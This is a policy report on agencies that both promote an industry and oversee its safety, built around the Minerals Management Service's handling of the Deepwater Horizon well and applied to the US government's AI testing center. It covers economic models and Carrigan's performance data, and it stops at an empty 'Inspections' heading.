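# Separating the promotion of AI from its safety oversight in government agencies, with the lessons of offshore drilling

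## What does it mean for one agency to promote an industry and oversee its safety?

From 1982 to 2010, one US agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and oversaw safety on the rigs. On April 20, 2010, one of those rigs, the Deepwater Horizon, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling more than four million barrels of oil into the sea. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, which wrote that MMS had from its creation "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", which conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe. The government split the agency into three, then merged two of them in July 2026. A similar pairing of tasks now exists in government offices that test artificial intelligence.

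An agency has a dual mandate when it has a legal or official duty both to promote an industry (or earn revenue from it) and to oversee its safety. Promotion means any task that benefits from the industry's growth, such as leasing, collecting royalties, attracting investment or defending national firms abroad. Safety oversight means setting safety rules, testing, inspecting, enforcing, and publishing the findings.

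The duty can come from a statute or from an official's order. A 1978 law required the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources, and MMS had to pursue that while also protecting workers and the sea. The Secretary of the Interior created MMS by order in 1982, without a vote of Congress, according to *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* by the Congressional Research Service analyst Hogue (2010).

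A regulator does not have a dual mandate just because it must weigh the cost of a rule against its benefits, as many regulators must. That could be called two goals, but the George Washington University researchers Carrigan and Poole point out in *Structuring Regulators* (2015) that it could as easily be called one, efficient regulation. An agency that must prevent several kinds of harm does not necessarily have a dual mandate either. The US Environmental Protection Agency regulates air, water and solid waste and has to choose among them, but none of those jobs goes better when polluters sell more.

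Staff under a dual mandate often face goal ambiguity, or uncertainty about which of the agency's aims comes first. Carrigan and Poole use earlier scholars' definition of it as "the level of interpretive leeway in deciding on priorities among multiple goals". An inspector has a good deal of this leeway when deciding whether to delay a permit over a doubtful well design, knowing that the agency also wants the well drilled.

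The two ideas do not always go together, though. Britain's former Financial Services Authority oversaw both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers. Both tasks are oversight, yet before the 2008 financial crisis the agency focused on the treatment of customers and neglected soundness. The reverse happened at the US Forest Service, which must both protect forests and produce timber. For much of its history, it trained its rangers to put timber first. The rangers made consistent decisions with little confusion about priorities, but such clarity does not help the goal that ranks last.

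### Four kinds of promotion

Earning revenue is the easiest kind of promotion to see. In the five years before the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected an average of more than $13 billion a year from energy and mineral leases, on an annual budget of about $348 million. Whoever depends on that money has a reason to want production to continue. The agency's own incentive is less obvious because it depends on which payments the agency keeps. MMS offset part of its budget with fees from leases that were not yet producing oil or gas. According to an analysis that Carrigan and Poole report, those fees gave MMS a reason to be strict, because the more often it refused companies permission to produce, the more fees it would collect.

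Developing a resource is a separate task from collecting revenue from it, even where the same office does both. The agency decides which areas to open and how fast. It might lease them at low prices to speed up drilling, which would serve development at the expense of revenue. MMS managed 1.7 billion acres of seabed, which supplied about a quarter of US oil production. The Canada-Nova Scotia Offshore Petroleum Board likewise leased public property for exploration and regulated the production that followed.

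Governments usually take on revenue and resource development because the state owns something. They can take on raising competitiveness simply because they want their firms to do well, and can pursue it by attracting investment, speeding up approvals or shaping technical standards to suit domestic companies. The US government's AI testing center has a task of this sort. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body. Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes work to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence.

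CAISI's mission also includes the remaining kind of promotion, representing an industry abroad. The center is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An oil leasing agency has a motive to hurry permits, whereas an office that argues abroad that a testing rule is unnecessary has a motive to keep quiet about evidence, including its own, that the rule would catch problems. This is a conflict of interest even if no one acts on the motive.

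### Degrees of separation

Structural separation places promotion and safety oversight in different organizations. Nearly every government both promotes industries and oversees their safety, and nearly every large ministry has some task that competes with its regulatory work. It is therefore useful to ask how far up the chain of command one person becomes responsible for both.

A weak form of separation gives the two tasks their own offices inside one agency. MMS separated revenue collection from offshore operations this way. Each had its own associate director under the agency's director, and only a few senior officials dealt with both. Leasing and safety were less separate, because both belonged to the offshore division, under a single associate director. Managers can separate groups further without changing the organization chart. Carrigan and Poole describe agencies that house the groups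 in different cities, hire them from different professions or keep their records on separate computer systems.

A stronger form gives each task its own bureau and director, under one official. After the break-up of MMS, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety. Their reporting lines met at the Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management, two levels higher than they had inside MMS. Revenue went to the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR), under a different assistant secretary, so revenue and safety shared only the Secretary of the Interior as a common superior within the department. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order of July 10, 2026, put leasing and safety back under one director in the new Marine Minerals Administration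 (MMA) and left revenue with ONRR.

When promotion and safety oversight belong to separate ministries, the lowest official with authority over both is the head of government. If an energy ministry leased the seabed and a labor ministry inspected the rigs, neither minister could end a dispute by overruling a subordinate, and a serious one would go to the president or prime minister.

The strongest form of separation is an independent regulator that the legislature creates by law. In the usual American version, three or five commissioners serve fixed terms, often with seats balanced between the parties, and the president may not dismiss them without good cause. Such a regulator can sit inside a department, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sits inside the Department of Energy. The aim is that no one in the executive branch controls both promotion and safety oversight, and only the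 legislature, which wrote both mandates, has authority over both.

In the United States that description is now partly out of date. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that on June 29, 2026 the Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says the decision lets presidents remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will; the Court dealt with the Federal Reserve in a separate case. So even if a separate commission oversees safety, in most cases it now answers to the same president as the agency promoting the industry, as an ordinary department would.

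A commission still has some independence after the ruling, because only Congress can change its duties and it may have its own income. Carrigan and Poole note that many scholars consider that income more important than protection from dismissal, because an agency that depends on yearly appropriations remains under the control of whoever approves them. They treat independence as a matter of degree, and cite research that found no single feature common to all the US agencies called independent.

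An agency can be independent of ministers and still have a conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, was an independent agency that both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. A 2009 bill would have moved the Minerals Management Service (MMS) out of the Interior Department but kept leasing and revenue collection in the same agency as safety oversight.

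It also matters who can undo the arrangement. Secretaries of the Interior used orders, under powers that date from 1950, to create MMS, split it and merge two of its successors. Congress can take such powers away, and did so for the agency that manages US nuclear weapons. A law that only creates a post gives less protection. In 1994 Congress established a Special Trustee to oversee the Interior Department's handling of American Indian funds. Five years later the Secretary placed a deputy he had chosen between the trustee and most of the trustee's staff, and the trustee resigned within days.

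Settling disputes at a higher level has drawbacks. Hogue expected that after a split, disputes that a director used to settle would go to an assistant secretary. More people would see them and more views would be heard, but decisions would need more signatures, and each bureau would understand less of the other's work. The government had created MMS partly because two separate agencies had failed to coordinate, which left hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas revenue uncollected.

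### Other causes of lax oversight

A dual mandate is one of several problems that can each weaken a regulator on its own. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) found that MMS suffered from conflicting purposes, pressure from politicians and industry, a growing shortage of technical expertise, and far too little money.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. It can happen to an agency whose only job is safety, for example when its staff expect to work for the industry later. An agency with a dual mandate is not necessarily captured. If the law requires it to speed up drilling and it does so, it is following the law, even if safety suffers. Hogue similarly distinguishes a conflict of mission, which belongs to the organization, from a conflict of interest, which belongs to a person. MMS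 also had problems with personal conduct, including allegations of sex and drugs involving its employees and the industry. Ethics rules can address such conduct but not a conflict between an agency's two duties.

A simpler explanation for weak oversight is lack of money. Scholars have argued that Congress and the president left the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US financial markets, without the funds to do its job. That explanation would hold whether or not the commission also had to promote the industry. An agency can likewise lack expertise when an industry's technology changes faster than the agency can hire experts.

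The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, offers an unusually clean example of political pressure on an agency with no industry to promote. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who was sympathetic to business, as its general counsel. The number of lawsuits it filed fell almost at once, which went against the staff's culture, and rose just as abruptly when Connolly left.

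A rough way to tell these causes apart is to ask which would remain after a reorganization. Moving leasing out of MMS would not have given the agency more engineers or stopped a senator from calling about a permit. But the causes interact. According to the National Commission, MMS's mixed duties made it more susceptible to outside pressure, because anyone who wanted faster approvals could appeal to a goal the agency already had.

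### Regulators and AI institutes

Most of what scholars know about dual mandates comes from studying regulators, which can compel companies to act. The order that created the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement gave it authority to inspect, investigate, summon witnesses, levy penalties, and suspend or cancel operations. The Department of the Interior counts more than 12,000 inspections a year under the offshore program. A company that refuses an inspection can lose the right to drill.

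In this report, an AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to compel or punish. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established under a new name in June 2025, according to NIST. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and its guidelines are also voluntary. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow CAISI to evaluate their models before release. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, enforces binding rules on the makers of general-purpose models.

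According to its published mission, CAISI has two jobs, though it is not a regulator. It evaluates AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and it defends American technology against foreign rules. Because both jobs sit within one center, the director or someone below the director supervises both.

A conflict of duties works differently at an institute without compulsory powers. Because it needs companies' consent to test their models, it has a reason to accommodate them even if no one has told it to promote the industry. It also has no permits to rush or fines to waive, so its leniency would leave less evidence than an oil regulator's. Any evidence would be in which models it chose to test and how much of the results it published.

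## Why might a dual mandate weaken safety work, and do agencies that have one perform worse?

Safety work can suffer under a dual mandate even when the staff are honest and no company lobbies them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic explanation. They studied a "principal", such as an employer, who needs an "agent", such as an employee, to do several jobs but can reward only what it can measure. When one job can be measured precisely and another only roughly, a strong reward for the first draws effort away from the second. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) illustrates this with a cashier who must scan items and be warm to customers. The scanner records exactly how many items went through, but the manager has to judge warmth from customer feedback. If the store pays by the item, it can expect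 fast scanning and little conversation.

An agency that both collects royalties and inspects drilling rigs can measure its revenue much more easily than its effect on safety. It can report revenue to the dollar every year, but serious accidents are rare, and a year without one may be due more to luck than to inspections. The legislators and ministers who oversee the agency will therefore find it easier to reward revenue than safety, through bigger budgets, praise or promotions for its managers.

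### A worked example

A small version of the model, with invented numbers, shows what the effect depends on. Let r be the amount of revenue work an agency does and s the amount of safety work. The total burden on the agency, in time, effort and friction with companies, is ½(r² + s² + 2krs). Because of the squares, each extra unit of a task adds more to the burden than the one before. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. If k is positive, doing more of one task makes the other harder, as when the same engineers must handle both or when a safety check delays production.

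The agency's overseers reward it a for each unit of revenue work and b for each unit of safety work. It keeps adding safety work until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when s + kr = b. The same reasoning for revenue gives r + ks = a. Solving the two equations gives:

s = (b − ka) / (1 − k²)

Because the reward for revenue, a, has a minus sign in front of it, raising that reward lowers safety work even if the reward for safety stays the same. The table uses k = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

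| Reward for revenue work (a) | Revenue work, combined agency | Safety work, combined agency | Safety work, separate agency | Separation raises safety work if it wastes less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | (no gain) |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | one third of the effort |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 | two thirds of the effort |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | all of the effort |

An agency that does only safety work has costs of ½s², so it settles at s = b = 0.4 however much the government wants revenue. The last column accounts for effort lost through separation. Suppose the separate agency wastes a share c of its effort because it lacks the leasing staff's data or has to repeat their work. Its useful safety work is then 0.4(1 − c). When a is 0.4, this exceeds the combined agency's 0.27 only if c is below one third. When a is 0.8, separation helps unless the agency wastes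 all its effort. In this model, deciding whether to split an agency therefore requires knowing how strongly its overseers reward revenue.

The example favors separation in two ways. When a is 0.4, the two separate agencies have total effort costs of 0.16, compared with about 0.11 for the combined agency. Part of the extra safety therefore comes from a larger total effort, which someone has to fund. The example also assumes that politicians keep rewarding safety at 0.4 after the split. If they lose interest in an agency that brings in no money, b falls, and so does safety work.

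Overseers could also keep the agency whole and change the rewards. With a at 0.8, the combined agency would do 0.4 units of safety work if b rose to 0.7. But a large reward for safety has to be based on some measure, such as the number of inspections, which staff may be able to raise without making anyone safer. Overseers could instead reward revenue less. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this logic to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output. They also thought their model could explain bureaucratic constraints and how organizations divide tasks among jobs.

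A combined agency can also favor safety over revenue. After a disaster, the public may care about little besides safety, and if b rises to 0.8 while a stays at 0.4, the agency does 0.8 units of safety work and no revenue work. The model thus predicts that an agency with a dual mandate will prioritize whatever its overseers focus on, and between disasters they tend to focus on revenue.

All of this assumes k is positive. If k is negative, doing one task makes the other easier. With k at −0.5 and both rewards at 0.4, the combined agency does 0.8 units of safety work, twice as much as a separate safety agency would.

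It can be hard to tell which case applies, as with the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates and also supervises banks. At a congressional hearing in March 2010, defenders of the arrangement argued that contact with banks gave the Fed data it needed for monetary policy, and that its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Opponents replied that the Fed might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks it supervises. Both sides could be right. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation that recounts the hearing, explains that two goals can conflict while the tasks that serve them still support each other.

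### Neglect, collusion and confusion

The legal scholar Eric Biber applied similar reasoning to public agencies in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). An agency with several goals, he argued, tends to neglect secondary goals that are hard to measure or that interfere with its main one. The Forest Service's preference for timber fits the pattern. One remedy he discussed is to give some power over the decisions to another agency that cares about the neglected goal. Carrigan's example is the Fish and Wildlife Service, which has such a role under the Endangered Species Act.

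*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, gives another reason to divide authority. In the paper's model, regulators learn things that a firm wants to hide, and the firm can offer them favors to keep quiet. A single regulator who knows everything also knows how much its silence is worth. When two regulators each hold part of the information, neither can be sure what the other will report, so neither knows the value of its own silence. This makes corrupt bargains harder to strike, so the government can prevent them with smaller rewards for honest reporting.

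This argument gives a government reason to split its regulators only if they might be dishonest. It isn't specific to promotion, and it supports moving leasing away from safety only if the two offices would learn different things that a company wants to hide.

Carrigan draws on earlier research to describe several other ways that goal ambiguity can weaken an agency's work. Employees who are unsure of their agency's priorities spend time working out what they should be doing. Groups inside the agency lobby each other over which goal comes first. People who cannot see how their work affects the results lose some of their motivation. In 1999, the economists Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole added that officials work hard partly to build a reputation. When their work covers several tasks, outsiders find it harder to judge their ability from the results. Effort then does less for their careers, so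 they work less hard.

These theories imply different outcomes. In the multitask model, a dual-mandate agency shifts effort from safety to revenue, so it should be good at promotion and bad at safety. If the problem is instead confusion and weak career incentives, the agency should do worse at both.

### When combining the tasks is still worthwhile

Carrigan built a formal model to weigh the harm from confusion against the benefit of coordination. In the model, a politician has a budget of 1 to spend on two goals, preventing a large oil spill and collecting a set amount of tax. Achieving both is worth 1 + δ to her. Preventing the spill alone is worth α, collecting the tax alone is worth 1 − α, and achieving neither is worth nothing.

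If outside conditions are favorable to a goal, the chance of reaching it equals the share of the budget spent on it. If they are not, the chance is zero. Conditions are favorable to each goal half the time, and they can favor one goal while hurting the other. For example, a rise in the oil price makes it easier to collect a given sum in tax but harder to prevent spills, because companies drill more.

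If the politician creates two agencies, she must divide the budget between them before anyone knows the conditions. A combined agency sees the conditions for both goals before dividing the money, so it can direct it to where it will do some good. But the agency does not know α, which is how much the politician cares about spills compared with taxes, so it guards against a wrong guess by dividing the money more evenly than she would like.

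Carrigan shows that, as long as she would give each separate agency some of the budget, she should combine the goals when:

2δ(1 − ρ²) + (1 + ρ)²(4α − 2μ − 1)(2μ − 1) > 4(2α − 1)²

Here ρ is the correlation between the conditions for the two goals, and μ is the agency's best estimate of α. The first term is the gain from coordination. It grows with δ, the extra value she puts on achieving both goals. It is largest when ρ is zero, because she can then least predict how conditions will affect the two goals together. The second term reflects the agency's understanding of her priorities. If the agency is right about which goal she prefers, this term shrinks as the agency becomes less confident.

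A numerical example based on his formulas shows how much the outcome can depend on whether a combined agency knows her priorities. Suppose she cares mostly about spills (α = 0.9), with δ at 1.2 and ρ at 0.5. Two separate agencies then give her an expected value of 0.451. A combined agency gives her 0.475 if it knows her priorities and 0.425 if it has no idea which goal she prefers. When conditions favor both goals, the informed agency spends 83 percent of the budget on preventing spills, while the uninformed one spends half. In this example, the combined agency must be about two-thirds sure of her preference, and right, before it does better than two separate ones.

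The model leaves out much of what worries critics of dual mandates. Its agencies are perfectly loyal and success means whatever the politician wants, so if she prefers revenue, an agency that neglects safety is serving her well. Assuming loyalty also biases the comparison towards combining the mandates. An agency that shares the politician's aims, knows her priorities and has more information than she does cannot do worse than her own advance guess, so in this model combining the mandates can be a mistake only if the agency is confused about her priorities.

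In the model, separate agencies also cannot share what they have learned, and the politician cannot move money between them later. Real governments can do both, though it takes some effort. Carrigan defends the assumption of loyalty by citing research that found strong political control over agencies, and he says the assumption let him isolate the trade-off between confusion and coordination. It does, but the result is little help to a reader who suspects that the overseers themselves undervalue safety.

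### How combined agencies score

To test whether such agencies do worse, Carrigan used ratings from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal spending. Between 2002 and 2008, OMB used its Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) to rate the purpose, planning, management and results of nearly every federal program. Carrigan used only the results score, which ran from 0 to 100 and reflected how far a program had met its performance goals. He matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies and averaged the scores for each agency, giving more weight to programs with more money.

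OMB and the agencies had also sorted the programs by type. Carrigan called an agency a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one program of another type. He combined the ratings with a survey of federal employees, described below.

| Type of agency | Number | Average results score | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to agency goals |
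|---|---|---|---|
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored 9 points lower than all the other agencies as a group. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time if the two groups performed alike. The gap was 9.5 points when Carrigan adjusted for each agency's budget and political leaning, and also when he adjusted for budget and compared agencies within the same department.

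According to a Cato Institute review of his later book, multiple-purpose regulators scored 32 percent below other regulators and 17 percent below agencies that do not regulate. Those percentages appear to be the gaps divided by the lower score. "Below" implies dividing by the higher score, which gives 24 and 15 percent with the dissertation's averages.

A 9-point gap is large enough to matter but small compared with the differences within each group. Multiple-purpose regulators scored from 2.5 to 86.8. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen multiple-purpose regulator would outscore a randomly chosen agency from the rest more than a third of the time.

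The relevant comparison for splitting a regulator is with agencies that only regulate, and the gap there is about 15 points. But there were only 11 such agencies, so the averages and spreads that Carrigan reports are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from 1 to 30 points.

His category is also much wider than a dual mandate. A regulator that gives out research grants would count, even if the grants didn't help the firms it regulates. The average could therefore understate the harm from real conflicts, or it could reflect some other problem with running many kinds of program.

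### What the ratings measure

A results score measures whether a program met the goals set for it, not how often accidents happened, so a program with modest goals could score well. An offshore regulator might complete every inspection it had planned and still miss the flaw in a well that later blows out. Disasters are also too rare for seven years of ratings to show which regulators are good at preventing them. The Cato Institute's reviewer points out that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while destroying an industry or protecting established firms from competition.

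Politics also influenced the ratings. OMB worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher. Moving from an agency about as liberal as the Department of Labor to one about as conservative as the Department of the Interior added 11 points, more than the gap for multiple-purpose regulators. Carrigan adjusted for this, and raters had no obvious reason to be biased against multiple-purpose regulators in particular. OMB rated each program separately, often with different examiners for programs in the same agency, and agencies could appeal. Random mistakes by the examiners would have made the gap harder to detect.

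The scores also provide a rough test of whether multiple-purpose regulators neglect regulation for the sake of their other duties. These agencies averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on their other programs. Carrigan concludes that this contradicts the neglect theory. The result does fit theories that confusion or weak incentives hurt everything an agency does.

The test is weaker than it looks, though. If half the agencies neglected regulation and the other half neglected everything else, the two averages would also be about equal. An agency that cared little about safety might set itself easy safety goals and meet them. The "other" programs also include grants and research, not just promotion. The equal averages make it unlikely that these agencies usually put regulation behind their other work, but a particular agency may still have done so.

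Carrigan also checked whether combining any two kinds of program does harm. Agencies that combined research programs with others scored about the same as those that did not. Agencies that combined grant or loan programs with others scored somewhat lower, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The exception was programs in which federal employees deliver a service directly. Agencies that combined these with other programs scored 11 points lower, a slightly larger gap than the one for regulators. Whatever lowers the scores is therefore not limited to regulation.

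### Does confusion explain the gap?

The staff figures in the table come from the Federal Human Capital Survey of 2006 and 2008, which more than 200,000 employees answered each time. Carrigan measured how clear each agency's goals were by the share of its respondents who strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities". His measure relies on the people who have to act on the goals, while earlier researchers had mostly judged clarity themselves by reading an agency's plans and reports.

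Agencies whose staff were clearer about their goals tended to perform better. An agency where 7 percent more of the staff strongly agreed that they were clear about their goals scored about 4 points higher. That share was about 3 percentage points lower in multiple-purpose regulators. But when Carrigan adjusted for clarity, the performance gap only shrank from 9.5 points to 8.2, so on this measure confusion explains about a seventh of it. When he compared agencies within the same department, clarity had no detectable effect and the gap stayed at 9.5.

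He got similar results with two other measures of clarity, one that used the full range of answers and one that added survey questions about managers. But the survey would miss neglect like that at the Forest Service, where rangers clearly understood that timber came first.

Carrigan suggests that poor coordination explains the rest of the gap. Agencies can reduce confusion by keeping their groups apart, but the groups then find it harder to work together, and the government may have combined them because they needed to work together. He found signs of this in his study of the Minerals Management Service, but the cross-agency data include no measure of coordination, so the explanation remains a conjecture for federal agencies in general.

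### Helping and restraining the same firms

In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that US federal agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. Performance suffers most when an agency must both support and restrain the same people or firms. Employees at these agencies are less sure how their work relates to the agency's priorities, which helps explain the poor performance.

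The Social Security Administration faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when it began evaluating disability claims. Its employees had seen themselves as advocates for beneficiaries, but now they had to decide which claimants to turn away. The change severely disrupted a well-run agency. The former Immigration and Naturalization Service had to keep out illegal immigrants while helping foreign farm workers enter, and its staff had low morale.

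Having several duties thus seems to do less harm than having opposite duties towards the same party. A dual mandate over an industry usually creates such opposite duties. An oil company that bids for a lease also has rigs that need inspecting, and the US government's AI testing center evaluates models from the same developers whose interests it defends abroad. An agency that regulates one industry and funds research in an unrelated field is much less likely to face this conflict.

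The 2018 article supports concentrating reform on such cases, but it does not conclude that separation will fix them. An agency that ranks its goals may neglect the lowest-ranked ones, and if it separates the conflicting groups internally, they may fail to coordinate. Either problem can cancel the benefit of reducing the conflict.

### How much could selection explain?

Agencies with several mandates may have been likely to struggle anyway, because governments do not assign mandates at random. One reason is that officials tend to combine tasks that need close coordination, and such work is hard for any agency. Carrigan himself suggests that multiple-purpose regulators may score badly because their tasks are complex.

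Politics could produce the same pattern. The political scientist Terry Moe has argued that politicians sometimes design agencies to be inefficient because a slow agency is easier to control. The designers' intent would then explain both the mixed mandate and the poor results.

The number of programs an agency runs may also confound Carrigan's 2012 comparisons, which adjusted for budget but not for number of programs. An agency with more programs is more likely to have at least one regulatory program and one of another type, and Carrigan's 2018 article links having more programs to worse performance.

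Some kinds of selection would have made the gap he found look too small. If the government had broken up its worst combined agencies before or during the rating period, only the better ones would have remained in that group. The big reorganizations that followed the financial crisis and the Deepwater Horizon spill came too late to affect the ratings. The comparison within departments also helps, since it removes differences in senior leadership, policy area and interest groups between, say, Education and the Treasury. But agencies in the same department can have very different jobs. The Department of Labor, for example, contains one agency that inspects mines and another that oversees employee benefit plans.

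Carrigan could not follow the same agencies over time, which would have been more convincing, because OMB rated only some programs each year. His dissertation at one point treats the gap as the improvement to expect from separating the functions, about 20 percent for an average multiple-purpose regulator. The data do not support that inference, because they show only that two groups of agencies differ. An agency might keep its hard tasks, political enemies and low score after a split.

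In the 2017 book *Structured to Fail*, Carrigan reports that multiple-purpose regulators generally perform worse, but also argues that combining even conflicting goals can be better than dividing them. The two claims are compatible, because the first compares an agency with other agencies and the second compares it with what it would become if the government split it up. Testing the second claim requires cases in which a government separated the tasks. Such cases are hard to interpret because governments tend to make these changes after a disaster, when budgets, rules and public attention are also changing.

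## How did the offshore drilling regulator handle its conflicting duties before 2010?

The best-documented case of a government separating promotion from safety oversight began with a merger. In 1981 congressional committees held several hearings on the government's poor management of its oil, gas and other minerals. That July, Interior Secretary James Watt appointed a commission to investigate complaints that companies were paying less than they owed and that thieves were taking oil from the fields. The commission recommended putting the leasing work in one new agency. Watt signed the order creating the Minerals Management Service (MMS) on January 19, 1982, two days before the commission's report came out.

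Further orders gave MMS its staff and duties. According to Hogue, it took over the US Geological Survey's Conservation Division, the Bureau of Land Management's offshore minerals work, and the department policy office's job of scheduling lease sales. It also took over predicting where spilled oil would drift. Congress funded the new agency the following year. When the House Appropriations Committee endorsed the merger, it cited missing oil and money but did not mention rig accidents.

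By March 2010 MMS employed about 1,719 people. Each month its revenue program handled payments from roughly 2,100 companies on more than 29,000 leases, onshore and offshore. The agency collected about $37 for every dollar in its budget. Only the Internal Revenue Service brought in more money for the Treasury, according to Blumenthal and Bolstad's *US Agency Lets Oil Industry Write Offshore Drilling Rules* (2010). The Secretary of the Interior chose the MMS director without Senate consent, which was required for the heads of the two other bureaus under the same assistant secretary.

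The department's manual directed MMS to develop offshore minerals, protect workers and the sea, secure a fair return for the Treasury, and encourage the safest available technology. It did not rank these duties.

The White House gave a clearer signal in May 2001, when President George W. Bush ordered agencies to speed up projects that would increase energy production. A second order required them to describe in writing any harm to energy supply when they proposed a significant new rule. Three years later, MMS cut royalties on some natural gas from deep wells, citing its responsibility under the president's energy policy "to promote environmentally sound production". The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010) recounts these steps. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the memo for a hearing at which two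 of Bush's Interior Secretaries were due to testify, so its choice of material may be partisan. But it relies heavily on MMS documents and also criticizes Ken Salazar, the Democratic administration's Interior Secretary.

### One well's path through the agency

The Deepwater Horizon was drilling BP's Macondo well, 48 miles from shore in the Gulf of Mexico. MMS had approved the well in several stages over the previous three years.

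The first was a single environmental impact statement that MMS published in April 2007 for eleven planned lease sales in the Gulf, including the one that would offer the Macondo site. MMS reasoned that blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, were rare and short. It expected a blowout below the surface to have "a negligible effect" on fish and commercial fishing. It estimated that a spill of more than 1,000 barrels would most likely be 4,600 barrels, but the Macondo well released about 4.9 million.

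*Regulatory Blowout* (Flournoy, Andreen and colleagues, 2010) contrasts those two figures and concludes that MMS completely ignored the risk of a serious spill. The comparison is a little unfair, because the most likely size of a large spill is different from the worst-case size. But MMS also needed a worst-case estimate, and its review did not contain one. Until 1986, federal rules required agencies to analyze the worst case when they lacked important information about a project's effects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality then withdrew that requirement. Agencies still had to consider catastrophic effects that were unlikely but reasonably foreseeable, and *Regulatory Blowout* says that MMS routinely ignored this duty.

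In October 2007 MMS wrote a shorter environmental assessment for the individual sale and found no new significant impact, so it did not prepare a fuller statement. It held the sale on March 19, 2008. MMS accepted high bids worth $3.7 billion, the most in its history and more than ten times its annual budget. BP paid $34 million for the Macondo block. Secretary Dirk Kempthorne, who presided, told reporters that MMS had "won the championship". The agency's production and safety duties already conflicted at this stage, because it both judged the sale's environmental risk and ran the sale.

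BP next had to submit an exploration plan, which MMS approved on April 6, 2009. MMS gave the plan a "categorical exclusion", which exempts a class of projects from detailed environmental review because the agency expects them to have no significant effect. In the 13-page analysis it supplied, BP acknowledged that a spill could harm shore birds but considered serious harm unlikely because of the distance to land and the company's ability to respond.

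The plan contained no blowout scenario, an estimate of how fast and how long oil would flow and how much would escape. MMS regulations called for one, but in 2003 the agency had exempted companies in the Gulf except in a few categories. The plan also had no spill response plan for the site and referred instead to BP's plan for the whole region. MMS was not demanding about such plans. The Denver Post (2010) found that the agency had accepted one from BP that did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout and that listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals.

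MMS's reviews became less detailed as the project became more specific. The agency reviewed eleven lease sales together, then one sale, and then exempted the well itself, so it never studied what a major blowout at that site could do. Reusing an earlier review is reasonable when it covered the relevant danger, but MMS had assumed in the first review that a blowout would be brief, and it did not correct that assumption in the later ones.

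Congress was partly responsible for the hurry, because the law gave the department only thirty days to rule on an exploration plan. As Flournoy and colleagues explain, the law also required the department to approve a plan unless it would cause serious harm, and proof of such harm was rarely available. An MMS official who doubted a plan but lacked firm evidence therefore had little legal ground for refusing it.

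The last approval was the drilling permit, which MMS granted on May 22, 2009. BP asked for several changes as it drilled. On April 15, 2010, five days before the explosion, MMS approved BP's request to line the final part of the well with a single string of casing, a continuous steel pipe. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, this design left fewer barriers to the flow of gas but could save BP time and money. The committee's investigators listed it among five BP decisions that may have made a loss of control more likely.

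A company pays for an idle rig while it waits for a decision on an application to modify its permit, so it wants a quick answer. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), a review by three senior officials, says the New Orleans district office received 1,246 of these applications in 2005 and 2,136 in 2009, an increase of 71 percent. The 2009 figure works out to more than eight each working day. The National Commission on the spill gives the same percentage but describes it as growth in applications for drilling permits.

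The officials found that the district offices in the Gulf had too few engineers for this volume and no standard procedure for reviewing applications. The New Orleans office also received 15 to 20 calls a week outside working hours. The engineer on duty had to answer them without the permit database, because the agency had blocked outside connections to it for security reasons. Engineers told the officials that some companies phoned one district office after another until someone approved their request.

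### Inspections

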